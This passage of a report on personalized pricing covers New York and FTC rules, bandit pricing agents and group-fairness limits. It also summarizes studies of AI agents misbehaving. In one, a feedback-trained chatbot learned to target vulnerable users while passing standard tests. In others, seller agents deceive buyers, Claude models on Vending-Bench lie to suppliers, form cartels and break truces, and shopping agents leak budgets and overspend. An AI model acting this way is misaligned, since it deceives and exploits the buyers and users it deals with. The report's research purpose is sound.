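The passed bill would therefore end some discounts but leave most familiar kinds legal. Firms might still drop legal offers to avoid mistakes. *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), from the business group Partnership for New York City, predicts that companies facing different city and state rules would probably abandon all pricing programs that use customer data. The rules do conflict, but companies that earn money from discounts have a reason to redesign them instead.

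The ZipRecruiter study suggests that banning personal prices can make some people pay more even if all the familiar discounts remain. GeekWire's *Seattle weighs ban on surveillance pricing at grocery stores* reports that experts disagreed about whether Seattle's ban would save shoppers money. Both sides may be partly right, since a ban would lower prices for some people and raise them for others.

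The Business Council's *S.8623 May / A.9349 Torres* (2026) proposes an alternative that defines a "baseline price" as the price generally available in an area before discounts. A limit based on this price would not protect those who now pay more, because firms could get around it by raising the baseline and sending out coupons.

Under the One Fair Price Act, the reference price must be one that the seller has openly and actively offered to the public for a substantial and recent period. This would stop a shop from inventing a price of $82 to make $66 look like a bargain, but not from actually charging $82 to everyone who didn't qualify for a discount.

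Consumer groups want stronger enforcement as well as bans. Consumer Reports asked New York's governor to restore individuals' right to sue, which the legislature had removed from the One Fair Price Act. New York City's consumer agency, DCWP, asked for the same right in the city bill, which the agency would enforce with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. If a shop gains $1 from an illegal price, even the maximum fine deters it only when the chance of being fined is above one in 1,000. Private lawsuits might help find violations, but shoppers would still struggle to learn what other people paid.

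### What disclosure can do

New York State's current law requires sellers to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, according to the text on FindLaw, and the attorney general must first give the business a chance to stop. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, argued in federal court that the label violated its members' freedom of speech, but the law survived, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026).

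Like the EU's disclosure duty, the law doesn't require sellers to say whether the price is higher than usual, so a shopper given a personal discount would see the same sentence as one charged a personal surcharge. Connecticut's wording is more useful: "This price was increased using your personal data".

The effect of such labels depends on how many customers they drive away. In the earlier example of two website visitors, personal prices of $4 and $6 brought an expected profit of $4.00, compared with $3.30 from charging both $5. If a label on both personal prices drove away a share d of sales, the seller would do better with the single price when

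4.00 × (1 − d) < 3.30

so d would have to exceed 17.5 percent. With a label only on the $6 price, it would have to exceed 25 percent.

The evidence suggests that many labels won't have so large an effect. *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers* (OECD, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people in Ireland and Chile saw different notices about personalized pricing. The notices did little to help participants recognize and understand it, and had no significant effect on what they bought. The experiment tested only buyers' reactions, so it can't show whether sellers would change their prices to avoid displaying a label. Comparing prices in New York with those in neighbouring states before and after November 2025 could help answer that.

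The FTC's draft policy statement would require sellers to disclose that a price is personal, what it depends on and which type of data they used, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026). Under the draft, it would probably be enough, for example, to say that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on past purchases through the same account. The FTC acknowledged when it announced the draft that it has no power to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. It can act against deceptive and unfair practices, and it argues that shoppers expect a listed price to be the same for everyone.

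A shopper who reads this could log out, use a private browser window or buy elsewhere. Yet several of the FTC's examples, summarized by Willkie (2026), involve people with few such options. A food delivery company charges more when data suggest a customer can't easily leave home, a hotel raises its rate for a traveller attending a funeral, and a ride company charges more when a customer has no competitor's app on their phone.

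Disclosure could solve the last problem, because the customer can install another app. But the person who can't leave home may have no other way to get dinner, however clearly the company explains its price. The FTC could still argue that such a price is unfair. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. However, the draft objects to these prices when sellers don't adequately disclose them, so a company that did explain its price would have a good argument that it had followed the FTC's advice.

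## How a pricing agent comes to exploit buyers

A pricing agent is software that chooses or negotiates prices to meet a stated objective, usually profit. It can exploit vulnerable people even if nobody designed it to look for them. It learns what to charge from buyers' refusals, and because vulnerable people often refuse less, it can learn to charge them more.

### A program that learns from refusals

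A contextual bandit is a simple pricing agent. It tries several prices, records who buys, and settles on the price that earns most from each kind of visitor. (The name compares it to a gambler working out which of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", pays best.)

Suppose the app that sold Marta her fridge sets prices this way and has no distress score. The fridge costs the app €280, and the program can charge €350, €420 or €490 (all invented figures). The only information the program has about each visitor is whether one of their card payments has recently failed.

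In the first round, the program has no sales data, so it picks prices at random. Of the 300 visitors without a failed payment, 100 see each price. Forty buy at €350, 15 at €420 and five at €490. The average profit per visitor is €28 at €350, €21 at €420 and €10.50 at €490, so €350 becomes the usual price for this group.

Another 60 visitors have had a failed payment, and 20 of them see each price. From the second round on, the program shows 90 percent of each group the price that has earned the most from that group so far. It splits the rest between the other two prices, in case its early estimates were wrong. The table shows its running totals for visitors with a failed payment.

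| After round | €350: sales, profit per visitor | €420: sales, profit per visitor | €490: sales, profit per visitor | Usual price in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 20, €35.00 | 9 of 20, €63.00 | 7 of 20, €73.50 | €490 |
| 2 | 12 of 23, €36.52 | 10 of 23, €60.87 | 17 of 74, €48.24 | €420 |
| 3 | 13 of 26, €35.00 | 35 of 77, €63.64 | 18 of 77, €49.09 | €420 |

A few lucky sales made €490 look best at first, but only 10 of 54 people accepted that price in the second round, and the program switched to €420. At €420, about 45 in every 100 of these visitors buy, compared with 50 at €350. Five more people go without a fridge, but the app earns €70 more on each of the 45 remaining sales, so its profit per 100 visitors rises from €3,500 to €6,300.

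The pricing agent charges visitors more if they have had a payment fail, because they refuse higher prices less often than other visitors. Nothing in its program refers to distress, and it has no record of whether a buyer later missed a rent payment.

Something similar may have happened at Princeton Review, whose prices were higher in areas with many Asian residents. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests that the company may have tested prices by neighbourhood and found that people in some areas bought just as much at higher prices. This is a guess, and the company gave a different explanation.

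### Agents that also choose their words

An agent built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can ask questions, recommend products and make claims about them, as well as set prices. If its training rewards whatever leads to a sale, it may learn which words persuade which people to buy.

An early demonstration that a model can learn to target vulnerable people involved a chatbot rather than a pricing agent. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few, simulated as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable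 in this way, the model learned to identify and encourage them while treating everyone else appropriately. It could do so even when the users' descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

After training with 2 percent of such users, the model scored the same as before on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, so these tests did not detect the change. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data sometimes backfired. A travel-booking version of the model stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of booking at all. The study is evidence for the mechanism but not for how sellers' agents behave, because other language models played the users and the reward was approval instead of money.

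In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, as a seller and rewarded it directly for making money, measured as its share of the gains from trade. The seller haggled with a buyer, also a language model, over groceries such as a kilogram of rice for up to six rounds. Each round, both named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

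When the trained seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer didn't know the seller's, one version of the seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money. Although nothing in the reward favoured deception, a second model acting as judge rated the sellers' honesty up to 0.72 points lower after training, on a scale from 0 to 4.

Five newer models without this training were much worse at using the information they had. When only the seller had both limits, its messages were usually misleading, yet the buyer still got between 58 and 70 percent of the gains. Uninformed buyers opened with low bids, and informed sellers conceded. *PrefBench* (2026), a test in which models negotiate personalized prices with simulated customers, also found that untrained models closed many deals but earned less profit than that would suggest. Information about what a buyer will pay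 is therefore not enough for a model to exploit them, but training for profit can teach it how.

A skilled negotiator can discover the most a buyer will pay without any prior data. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), the most successful sellers opened far above cost and lowered their price over several rounds. Buyers who conceded quickly revealed what they would pay and kept less of the gains from trade. Real customers who are tired or in a hurry would probably concede quickly too.

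Sellers can also pressure buyers. *EvoEmo* (2025) reports that seller agents optimized for their own payoff threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and that some made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it.

### Charging for ignorance

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested whether a model takes advantage of customers who don't know what they need. Their markets resemble car repair. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert who treats it can tell which. The expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and fixes either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and fixes only the small problem. Unless the rules prevent it, the expert can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

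OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played four experts and four customers in each market. Without instructions about what to value, the experts generally tried to cheat customers when the rules allowed it, and they kept doing so over 16 rounds. In single-round markets, telling the experts to value equal payoffs or the total payoff almost ended the cheating. The customers looked mainly for low prices and failed to consider the incentives those prices gave experts.

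Competition still kept prices below those in similar experiments with people. All customers were equally uninformed, so the test can't show whether the model would single out the least informed, or charge more to old or desperate customers.

### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model can run a simulated vending machine business by emailing suppliers, ordering stock and setting prices. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version lasts a simulated year, and each model's main score is an average over five runs. In a competitive version called Arena, several models each run a machine and can email one another.

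Andon Labs, the AI safety company that created the test, has repeatedly found misconduct. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less. The model also planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. It formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

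Futurism reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. This resembles charging someone more because they are in need, but the buyers were other simulated businesses. The machines' ordinary customers all face the same price, so the test provides little evidence about personalized pricing.

A simulated vending contest shows what can happen when money is the only measure of success. Claude Opus 5 finished the three-model contest with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model also broke 11 truces with rivals and paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs. The refund figure is hard to judge without knowing how many customers had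 a valid complaint.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that another Claude model behaved better and earned less. This could mean that misconduct raises earnings in this simulation, although the models also differ in other ways. *AutoVend* (2026) lists several newer simulated shops and notes that sellers in such tests are scored mainly on their accumulated economic results. A model that made money by exploiting customers would therefore score well.

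*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examined sellers' reasoning for plans to cheat in another simulated market, where buyers could rely only on sellers' reputations. It reports that every seller, without being told to, planned to cheat near the end, when a bad reputation would no longer harm it.

### Real shops and real customers

Results from real shops are less alarming so far. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with models deciding what to stock and what to charge (*Safety Report August 2025*). In an office shop that Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, customers manipulated the model into selling items at large losses (*Project Vend 2*). But that was an early model that hadn't been trained as a shopkeeper, and customers were testing it for fun.

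*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run by the vendor of a sales agent called Javo. From May to September 2026, the vendor randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 live websites to Javo, a general-purpose model with the same interface, or no agent. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent compared with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, the share who bought was 21.6 percent higher with Javo than with the general-purpose model.

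Javo was trained in a similar way to the bandit, but it learned to choose words instead of prices. It learned to prefer replies that were followed by a purchase, booking or other progress over replies that were followed by the customer stalling or leaving. It couldn't personalize prices, because a filter checked every price and discount against the site's own data. Returns, complaints and unsupported claims stayed within limits set in advance. But these measures are averages across customers, and they might barely change if the harm were confined to 2 percent of customers, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

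Conversation can also steer people without their noticing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 readers chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
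| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

(Readers who noticed no bias count as zero in the last column.) The chatbots persuaded people because the researchers had instructed them to, and the readers didn't pay for their books. These readers were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered $1 instead, so persuasion didn't clearly leave them with books they valued less. But a seller's agent with the same ability could direct people towards whatever earned it the most.

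### Agents that shop for buyers

A buyer's own agent could remove some of the weaknesses that sellers profit from, because it doesn't get tired or anxious and could compare 20 shops for Marta while her freezer thaws. But it can't create competition where there is none, and buyers' agents did consistently worse against a single seller in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026). Sellers can also influence what an agent finds. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites research in which text planted on web pages made AI search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'.

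A shopping agent may also reveal how much its user would pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a model shop for headphones in 720 simulated conversations. In half of them, the model's instructions described the customer, for example as a consultant who flies often, but gave no budget. In the other half, the instructions gave a budget and told the model to keep it secret. Another model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

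With customer descriptions, the estimate rose by about $100 on average for each $100 increase in the customer's limit. With secret budgets, it rose by only $21. Deleting clues such as the customer's job from the conversations barely helped hide the limit, because the agent's questions and reactions to prices still revealed it. However, the researchers chose each limit and wrote a description to match it, so real people's descriptions may be less revealing.

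Giving a buyer's agent a budget carries risks. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products such as cars and electronics in simulated sales. Many buyers' agents revealed their budgets despite instructions not to, and some then paid more than the list price. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in about 12 percent of cases. Overspending was most common when budgets were low, which is when users can least afford it.

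An agent can work against its user even without a seller's influence. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models access to the emails and personal details of 32 invented users, then asked them to recommend flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users for the same requests.

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. For two other leading models the gap was about $20, and a firm price limit nearly closed the gap for most capable models. The agents failed to follow a simple instruction, but they were not exploiting financial distress, because poorer users generally saw cheaper flights than they would have if the agent had known nothing about them. The EU's proposed rule on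 agents' conflicts of interest might not help, because no merchant was paying the agents.

People with weaker agents also tend to get worse deals. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, buyers with weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more when they faced a strong seller. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude agents made 186 deals on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, each with a $100 budget.

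Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all the runs, a stronger agent got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying; the median price was $12. Participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fairest score. Of 28 people who had the weaker agent in one mixed market and the stronger one in the other, 11 preferred the weaker agent's results. None of them lost money from having the weaker agent, because Anthropic carried out only the deals from a market where everyone had the stronger model.

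## Limits on the data, prices and outcomes of a pricing system

One way to restrain a pricing agent is to keep profit as its goal but limit how it pursues it. These limits can apply to the data the agent uses, the prices it sets, or the outcomes for buyers. Research on such limits grew largely out of concern about discrimination, so it usually compares two groups, such as women and men or richer and poorer customers.

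In the table, 1 and 2 are the groups, x is the data the seller may use, P is the price a person faces, V is that person's willingness to pay, c is the cost of supply, and E₁ and E₂ are the averages over groups 1 and 2. The first three limits appear in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020), the next two in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, 2022), and the caps in *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022).

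| Limit | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Barred data | p(x, 1) = p(x, 2) | People with the same permitted data get the same price, whatever their group |
| Equal prices | P has the same distribution in both groups or, more weakly, E₁[P] = E₂[P] | Both groups face the same range of prices, or the same average price |
| Equal access | Pr₁(V ≥ P) = Pr₂(V ≥ P) | The same share of each group buys |
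| Equal surplus | E₁[max(V − P, 0)] = E₂[max(V − P, 0)] | The average member of each group gains the same amount |
| Equal value among non-buyers | E₁[V, given V < P] = E₂[V, given V < P] | Those who go without would have paid the same on average |
| Cap on the spread | highest P − lowest P ≤ ε, or highest P − c ≤ γ × (lowest P − c) | No price is too far above the lowest one |

### Barred data and proxies

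A seller can comply with a ban on using a trait by deleting one column from its database, but this may change little because other data often reveal the trait. For example, a name on a résumé or a person's browsing history can reveal gender (*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, 2025).

*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a paper from the lender Upstart, distinguishes simple proxies, which are single pieces of data, from complex proxies, which reveal a trait only in combination. Suppose 20 percent of an app's customers are in financial distress. Half of them shop late at night, and half have an old phone. Among other customers, each figure is 40 percent. Either fact alone raises the chance that a customer is in distress from 20 percent to only 24 percent. But if 40 percent of distressed customers and only 10 percent of the others have both traits, half of the customers with both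 are in distress. An inspector who checked each piece of data separately would probably approve both. The paper's proposed method would have the same difficulty, because it adjusts single features that reveal too much.

Removing every proxy would also remove useful information, such as an address that affects delivery costs. In the ZipRecruiter simulations, using less data sometimes left buyers worse off.

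A seller can charge groups different average prices without trying to evade a ban. Suppose a shop ignores ethnicity but charges $60 in one postcode and $50 in another. If 80 percent of group 1 and 30 percent of group 2 live in the expensive postcode, group 1 faces an average price of $58 and group 2 an average of $53. To equalize the averages without using ethnicity, the shop would have to charge the same in both postcodes. If it could use ethnicity, it could take $5 off group 1's price in each postcode, but neighbours would pay different prices because of their ethnicity. Kallus and Zhou prove, in a simple model of demand, that a seller required to equalize average prices earns less if it can't use group membership. In one special case, some members of both groups would also pay less if the seller could use it.

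Many sellers don't know which demographic group a customer belongs to, so they have to guess, for example from a surname and address. According to *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021), a guessing method designed to make as few errors as possible can still badly distort a check for discrimination.

### Why the group limits conflict

The earlier museum example, with 10,000 adults who would pay up to $10 and 6,000 students who would pay up to $6, shows how hard it is to satisfy several limits at once. Each column below gives the most profitable prices that meet one limit.

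| | Equal prices | Equal access | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult price, student price | $4, $4 | $5, $3 | $5.42, $2.45 |
| Share of adults and students who visit | 60%, 33% | 50%, 50% | 46%, 59% |
| Average surplus of adults and students | $1.80, $0.33 | $1.25, $0.75 | $1.05, $1.05 |
| Total welfare | $52,000 | $51,000 | About $50,300 |

Each set of prices meets its own limit and breaks the other two. Cohen and colleagues prove that no prices can equalize price, access, surplus and the value among non-buyers all at once if one group's average willingness to pay is higher than the other's. If a group faces a single price p, its average willingness to pay is

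E[V] = E[V, given V < p] × Pr(V < p) + E[max(V − p, 0)] + p × Pr(V ≥ p)

The right-hand side depends only on the four things to be equalized, so if all four were equal across the groups, the groups' average willingness to pay would have to be equal too.

The limits also differ in their effects on welfare. When values are spread evenly, as in the museum example, narrowing the price gap a little raises total welfare, but narrowing it too much can lead the seller to stop selling to one group. An example is the version of the museum with only 2,000 students, whose values run from $0 to $2.

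| Largest price gap allowed | Adult price, student price | Students who visit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $5, $1 | 1,000 | $39,000 |
| $3 | $4.50, $1.50 | 500 | $40,750 |
| $2 | $5, $5 | 0 | $37,500 |

The $3 limit raises total welfare because adults gain more than the students and the museum lose, but it makes students worse off even if a regulator introduced it to help them.

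Equal access and equal surplus lower total welfare in this model, but they may still be worthwhile. Suppose each visit costs the original museum $2. Its most profitable prices are then $6 for adults and $4 for students, and 40 percent of adults and 33 percent of students come. To equalize access, it charges adults $6.18 and students $3.71, and 38 percent of each group come. Students gain about $630, adults lose $690 and the museum loses $120. The change is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a dollar matters at least 1.3 times as much to students as to adults or the museum.

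Equalizing access in this example widens the gap between the two prices, so it conflicts with a rule requiring equal prices. Kallus and Zhou found a similar conflict in survey data on a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis in Sweden. Under the best single price, an estimated 24.2 percent of people with low incomes would buy the vaccine. Prices based on personal data, which an equal-price rule would forbid, would raise that share to 27.5 percent and increase revenue by almost 2 percent.

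A seller can apply a limit either when it estimates demand or when it sets prices. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan, 2026) compares these options for sellers that introduce a small amount of fairness. If the groups are equally large and have faced similar prices, an equal-price limit helps buyers more when the seller applies it while estimating demand. An equal-access limit helps them more when the seller applies it while setting prices.

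They also warn against requiring a model's predictions to be equally accurate for both groups, a common practice in machine learning. A model can meet this requirement by becoming less accurate for the group it predicted better. If the added error makes that group seem more sensitive to price, the seller lowers that group's price, but if the error makes the group seem less sensitive, the seller raises it. Either error satisfies the requirement. If the software picks one at random, buyers lose on average, at least while the requirement is mild.

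### Matched pairs

So far, the seller has usually set one price for each group. Strack and Yang study a monopolist that knows exactly what every buyer would pay. Its prices may depend on the cost of serving a person, but among people who cost the same to serve, both groups must face the same distribution of prices:

Pr₁(P ≤ t, given c) = Pr₂(P ≤ t, given c), for every price t and cost c

By comparison, US lending law requires lenders to offer the same interest rates to Black and white borrowers with the same expected cost of default.

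The seller can comply by pairing each buyer in one group with a buyer in the other and quoting both the same price. Suppose the groups are equally large and the product costs nothing to supply. For each pair, the seller either charges the lower of the two buyers' valuations and sells to both, or charges the higher and sells to one. If the buyers value the product at $4 and $6, the seller charges $4, because two sales at $4 earn $8 and one sale at $6 earns $6. If they value it at $2 and $9, the seller charges $9, because one sale at $9 earns more than two at $2, and the buyer who values it at $2 does not buy.

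| Buyer | Value | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | $2 | $9 | Doesn't buy |
| Group 1 | $4 | $4 | $0 |
| Group 2 | $6 | $4 | $2 |
| Group 2 | $9 | $9 | $0 |

Each group faces one price of $4 and one of $9, so the seller obeys the rule. It earns $17, compared with $15 if it matched the buyers the other way round and $21 under perfect price discrimination. The seller shows the $2 buyer a price of $9 only because this lets it charge $9 to someone in the other group.

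The pattern is similar in Strack and Yang's general model. Buyers with high values pay the full amount the product is worth to them, some with middling values pay less, and many with low values are priced out. The group whose members tend to have higher values always keeps some surplus. The other group keeps some only if values vary widely enough.

Whether this helps the people the law is meant to protect depends on why the groups differ in what they are willing to pay. If the disadvantaged group is poorer, its members will tend to be willing to pay less and may be priced out. If its members have fewer alternatives, they may be willing to pay more, which would put them in the group that is sure to keep some surplus.

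A group's average surplus also falls as its share of the market grows. Suppose the higher-value group has three times as many members as the other, so the seller in effect matches each $4 buyer with three $6 buyers. Charging $4 earns $16 and charging $6 earns $18, so the seller now charges $6. The $4 buyer is priced out, and the $6 buyers get no surplus.

The rule may cost the seller little. If one group's potential gains from trade are 40 percent higher than the other's, the seller can keep at least 77 percent of the total gains, whatever the groups' sizes. In simulations with groups of equal size and no production costs, the seller kept at least 95 percent, compared with less than 40 percent under a single price.

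A stricter version of the rule requires equal outcomes: both groups must buy equally often and pay the same prices. The seller then earns the most by matching buyers across the groups by rank and charging both buyers in each pair the lower of their two values. In the example, it would charge $2 to the pair with values of $2 and $6, and $4 to the pair with values of $4 and $9. Everyone buys, but group 2 gains $9 and group 1 gains nothing. In general, the stricter rule benefits the higher-value group and reduces the surplus of the lower-value group. Requiring equal surplus would be weaker still, because perfect price discrimination satisfies that rule but leaves every buyer with no surplus.

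### Caps on the spread of prices

A cap on the spread of prices doesn't require the seller or a regulator to know anyone's group. Xu and colleagues consider a monopolist that knows the most each buyer would pay but may not let its highest price exceed its lowest by more than a set amount or ratio. The monopolist's best strategy is to set a floor and a ceiling. People who value the product below the floor don't buy, those in between pay their full value, and those above the ceiling pay the ceiling price.

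Suppose production costs nothing and buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $10. The amounts below are averages per potential buyer.

| Limit | Range of prices | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 to $10 | $5.00 | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| Highest price at most $4 above the lowest | $3 to $7 | $4.10 | $0.45 | $4.55 |
| Highest price at most twice the lowest | $4 to $8 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $4.20 |
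| One price for all | $5 | $2.50 | $1.25 | $3.75 |

Both caps produce a $4 spread here, but the ratio cap leads to higher prices because the seller can raise its highest price by $2 for every $1 it adds to its lowest. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a given level of consumer surplus, a cap on the difference leaves the seller with at least as much profit as a cap on the ratio. They still see a practical case for ratio caps, because a regulator can apply the same ratio to cheap and expensive products.

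For common patterns of demand, tightening either cap raises consumer surplus but lowers profit and total welfare. Demand estimated from data on cans of Coke, cake, vaccines and 208,085 US car loan applications gave similar results. But if a few buyers value the product extremely highly, tightening a cap on the difference beyond a certain point can make buyers worse off. The model also assumes perfect information, which real sellers lack.

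Price limits can help or hurt a seller with imperfect information about demand. In one of Elmachtoub and colleagues' examples, a seller underestimates how sensitive a group is to price and would charge it 2.16 when the most profitable price is 2. A ceiling of 2 therefore raises both profit and consumer surplus. But a limit can also slow learning. *Fairness-Aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* studies a seller that must learn demand while keeping its prices for different groups close together. Over T rounds of sales, the seller's lost revenue grows at least in proportion to T^(4/5) in the worst case. At that rate, it needs 32 times as many rounds to halve its average loss per round.

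### Equality between groups, exploitation within them

None of these limits depends on why someone's price is high. Suppose the shop that sells heaters has 100 customers in each of two ethnic groups, and in each group ten people's boilers have just failed. The shop charges those 20 people $90 because they have an emergency, and charges everyone else $55. Both groups face the same distribution of prices, with an average of $58.50. If the two groups value heaters alike, they also have equal access and surplus. A $40 cap on the spread would allow the $35 difference too.

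Comparing groups can reveal exploitation when vulnerability is more common in one of them. If people with a long-term disability find it harder to switch insurers, comparing prices might show that they pay more. Equal-treatment law is also most useful in such cases. But group comparisons may miss the exploitation of someone whose boiler has failed, because this can happen in any household and the vulnerability ends once the boiler is repaired.

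A regulator might instead require the shop to offer people with emergencies, as a group, the same distribution of prices as other customers. Suppose ten visitors have broken boilers and 90 don't, and half of those 90 are only browsing and would not buy even at $55. The shop could quote $90 to the 45 browsers and to five of the people with broken boilers, and $55 to everyone else. Half of each group would then face each price. The shop would lose no sales by quoting $90 to the browsers, and five people would still pay more because of an emergency. An equal-access rule would not solve the problem, since people with broken boilers should be more likely to buy a heater. To comply with either rule, the shop would have to find out who had an emergency, which is the information it needs to exploit them.

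*Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets* (2022) requires similar prices for similar individuals, rather than comparing groups. How well this protects customers depends on what counts as similar. If the shop must ignore recent searches when it compares customers, a woman with a broken boiler should pay about the same as a neighbour with a similar home and income. But if her search for "emergency boiler repair" counts as a relevant difference, the shop can charge her $90 while the neighbour pays less.

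These limits can also forbid price differences that exploit nobody. A student discount may break a rule requiring equal prices across age groups, while the $90 heater price complies if boilers fail equally often in households of every age. To tell exploitation from a harmless price difference, a regulator would need to compare the heater price with what the same woman would have paid if her boiler had been working, rather than compare prices between groups.

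## Objectives that exclude gains from vulnerability

Barring the use of some data or requiring equality between groups does not change a pricing agent's objective, which still rewards it for profiting from panic and error. A designer could instead change the objective so that the agent gains nothing extra from a buyer's need or mistake but still profits from offering a lower price to someone who would otherwise go without.

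The earlier example of four buyers can serve as a test. The product costs $20 to supply. Ann and Ben each value it at $60, Dan values it at $35, and Cal would pay $90 for it even though it is worth $50 to him.

### Pricing to informed value

One option is to cap each buyer's price at informed value:

choose p to maximize (p − c) × q(p | x), subject to p ≤ v

where v is what the buyer would pay with correct beliefs. Cal then pays at most $50.

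| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dan | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single price | $60 | $60 | $60 | Doesn't buy | $120 | −$10 |
| Unrestricted personal prices | $60 | $60 | $90 | $35 | $165 | −$40 |
| Prices capped at informed value | $60 | $60 | $50 | $35 | $125 | $0 |

The cap costs the seller $40 compared with unrestricted personal prices, which is the amount Cal would have lost. The seller still earns $5 more than under a single price, because it makes $15 on Dan and gives up $10 on Cal. In the earlier example, Eve paid $40 for something worth $10 to her. The cap would also have prevented that sale, because the seller could have charged her at most $10, which is less than its cost of $20.

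Finding v is difficult because purchase records show only what people were willing to pay. A seller could show a random half of visitors the relevant facts, such as how much a heater will save. If 60 of every 100 visitors buy at $60 without the facts, but only 35 of every 100 do with them, about 25 of the 60 sales depended on a mistake, though the experiment doesn't show which ones. A seller that has the facts could show them to everyone, as Bar-Gill suggests, so the cap matters most for people who don't read or believe them.

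An agent that prices as if customers were informed can still harm them if it is uncertain about v. Suppose all customers like Cal believe the product is worth $90, but if informed, half would value it at $50 and half at $30. The agent would calculate an average profit per customer of $15 at a price of $50, which half would accept, and $10 at a price of $30, which all would accept, so it would charge $50. But the customers aren't informed, so they all buy, and half of them lose $20. Protecting them requires capping the price at $30, which cuts the profit on each sale from $30 to $10. A seller that estimates v itself therefore has a strong reason to estimate high.

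Correcting beliefs also does not help a buyer who is desperate but not mistaken. Suppose Eve is instead stranded and correctly values the product at $90. That is her informed value, so the cap lets the seller charge her $90.

### The same buyer without the vulnerability

A causal constraint covers both need and error. It requires that

p ≤ p₀

where p₀ is the price the same buyer would have faced without the vulnerability. If Eve would have paid at most $60 had she not been stranded, her price can't exceed $60. Cal's can't exceed $50, since that is what he would have paid without his mistake.

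The idea comes from research on discrimination. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision about a person fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. For prices, their condition is

Pr(P with A set to a = y | x, a) = Pr(P with A set to a′ = y | x, a), for every price y and every alternative a′

where A is the trait, a is its actual value and x is the person's other data. They argue that criteria based purely on statistical independence can't address how unfairness arises, which is also the weakness of the group limits discussed earlier. But their condition requires equality in both directions, so it would forbid a discount for someone in trouble. The limit p ≤ p₀ forbids only the surcharge.

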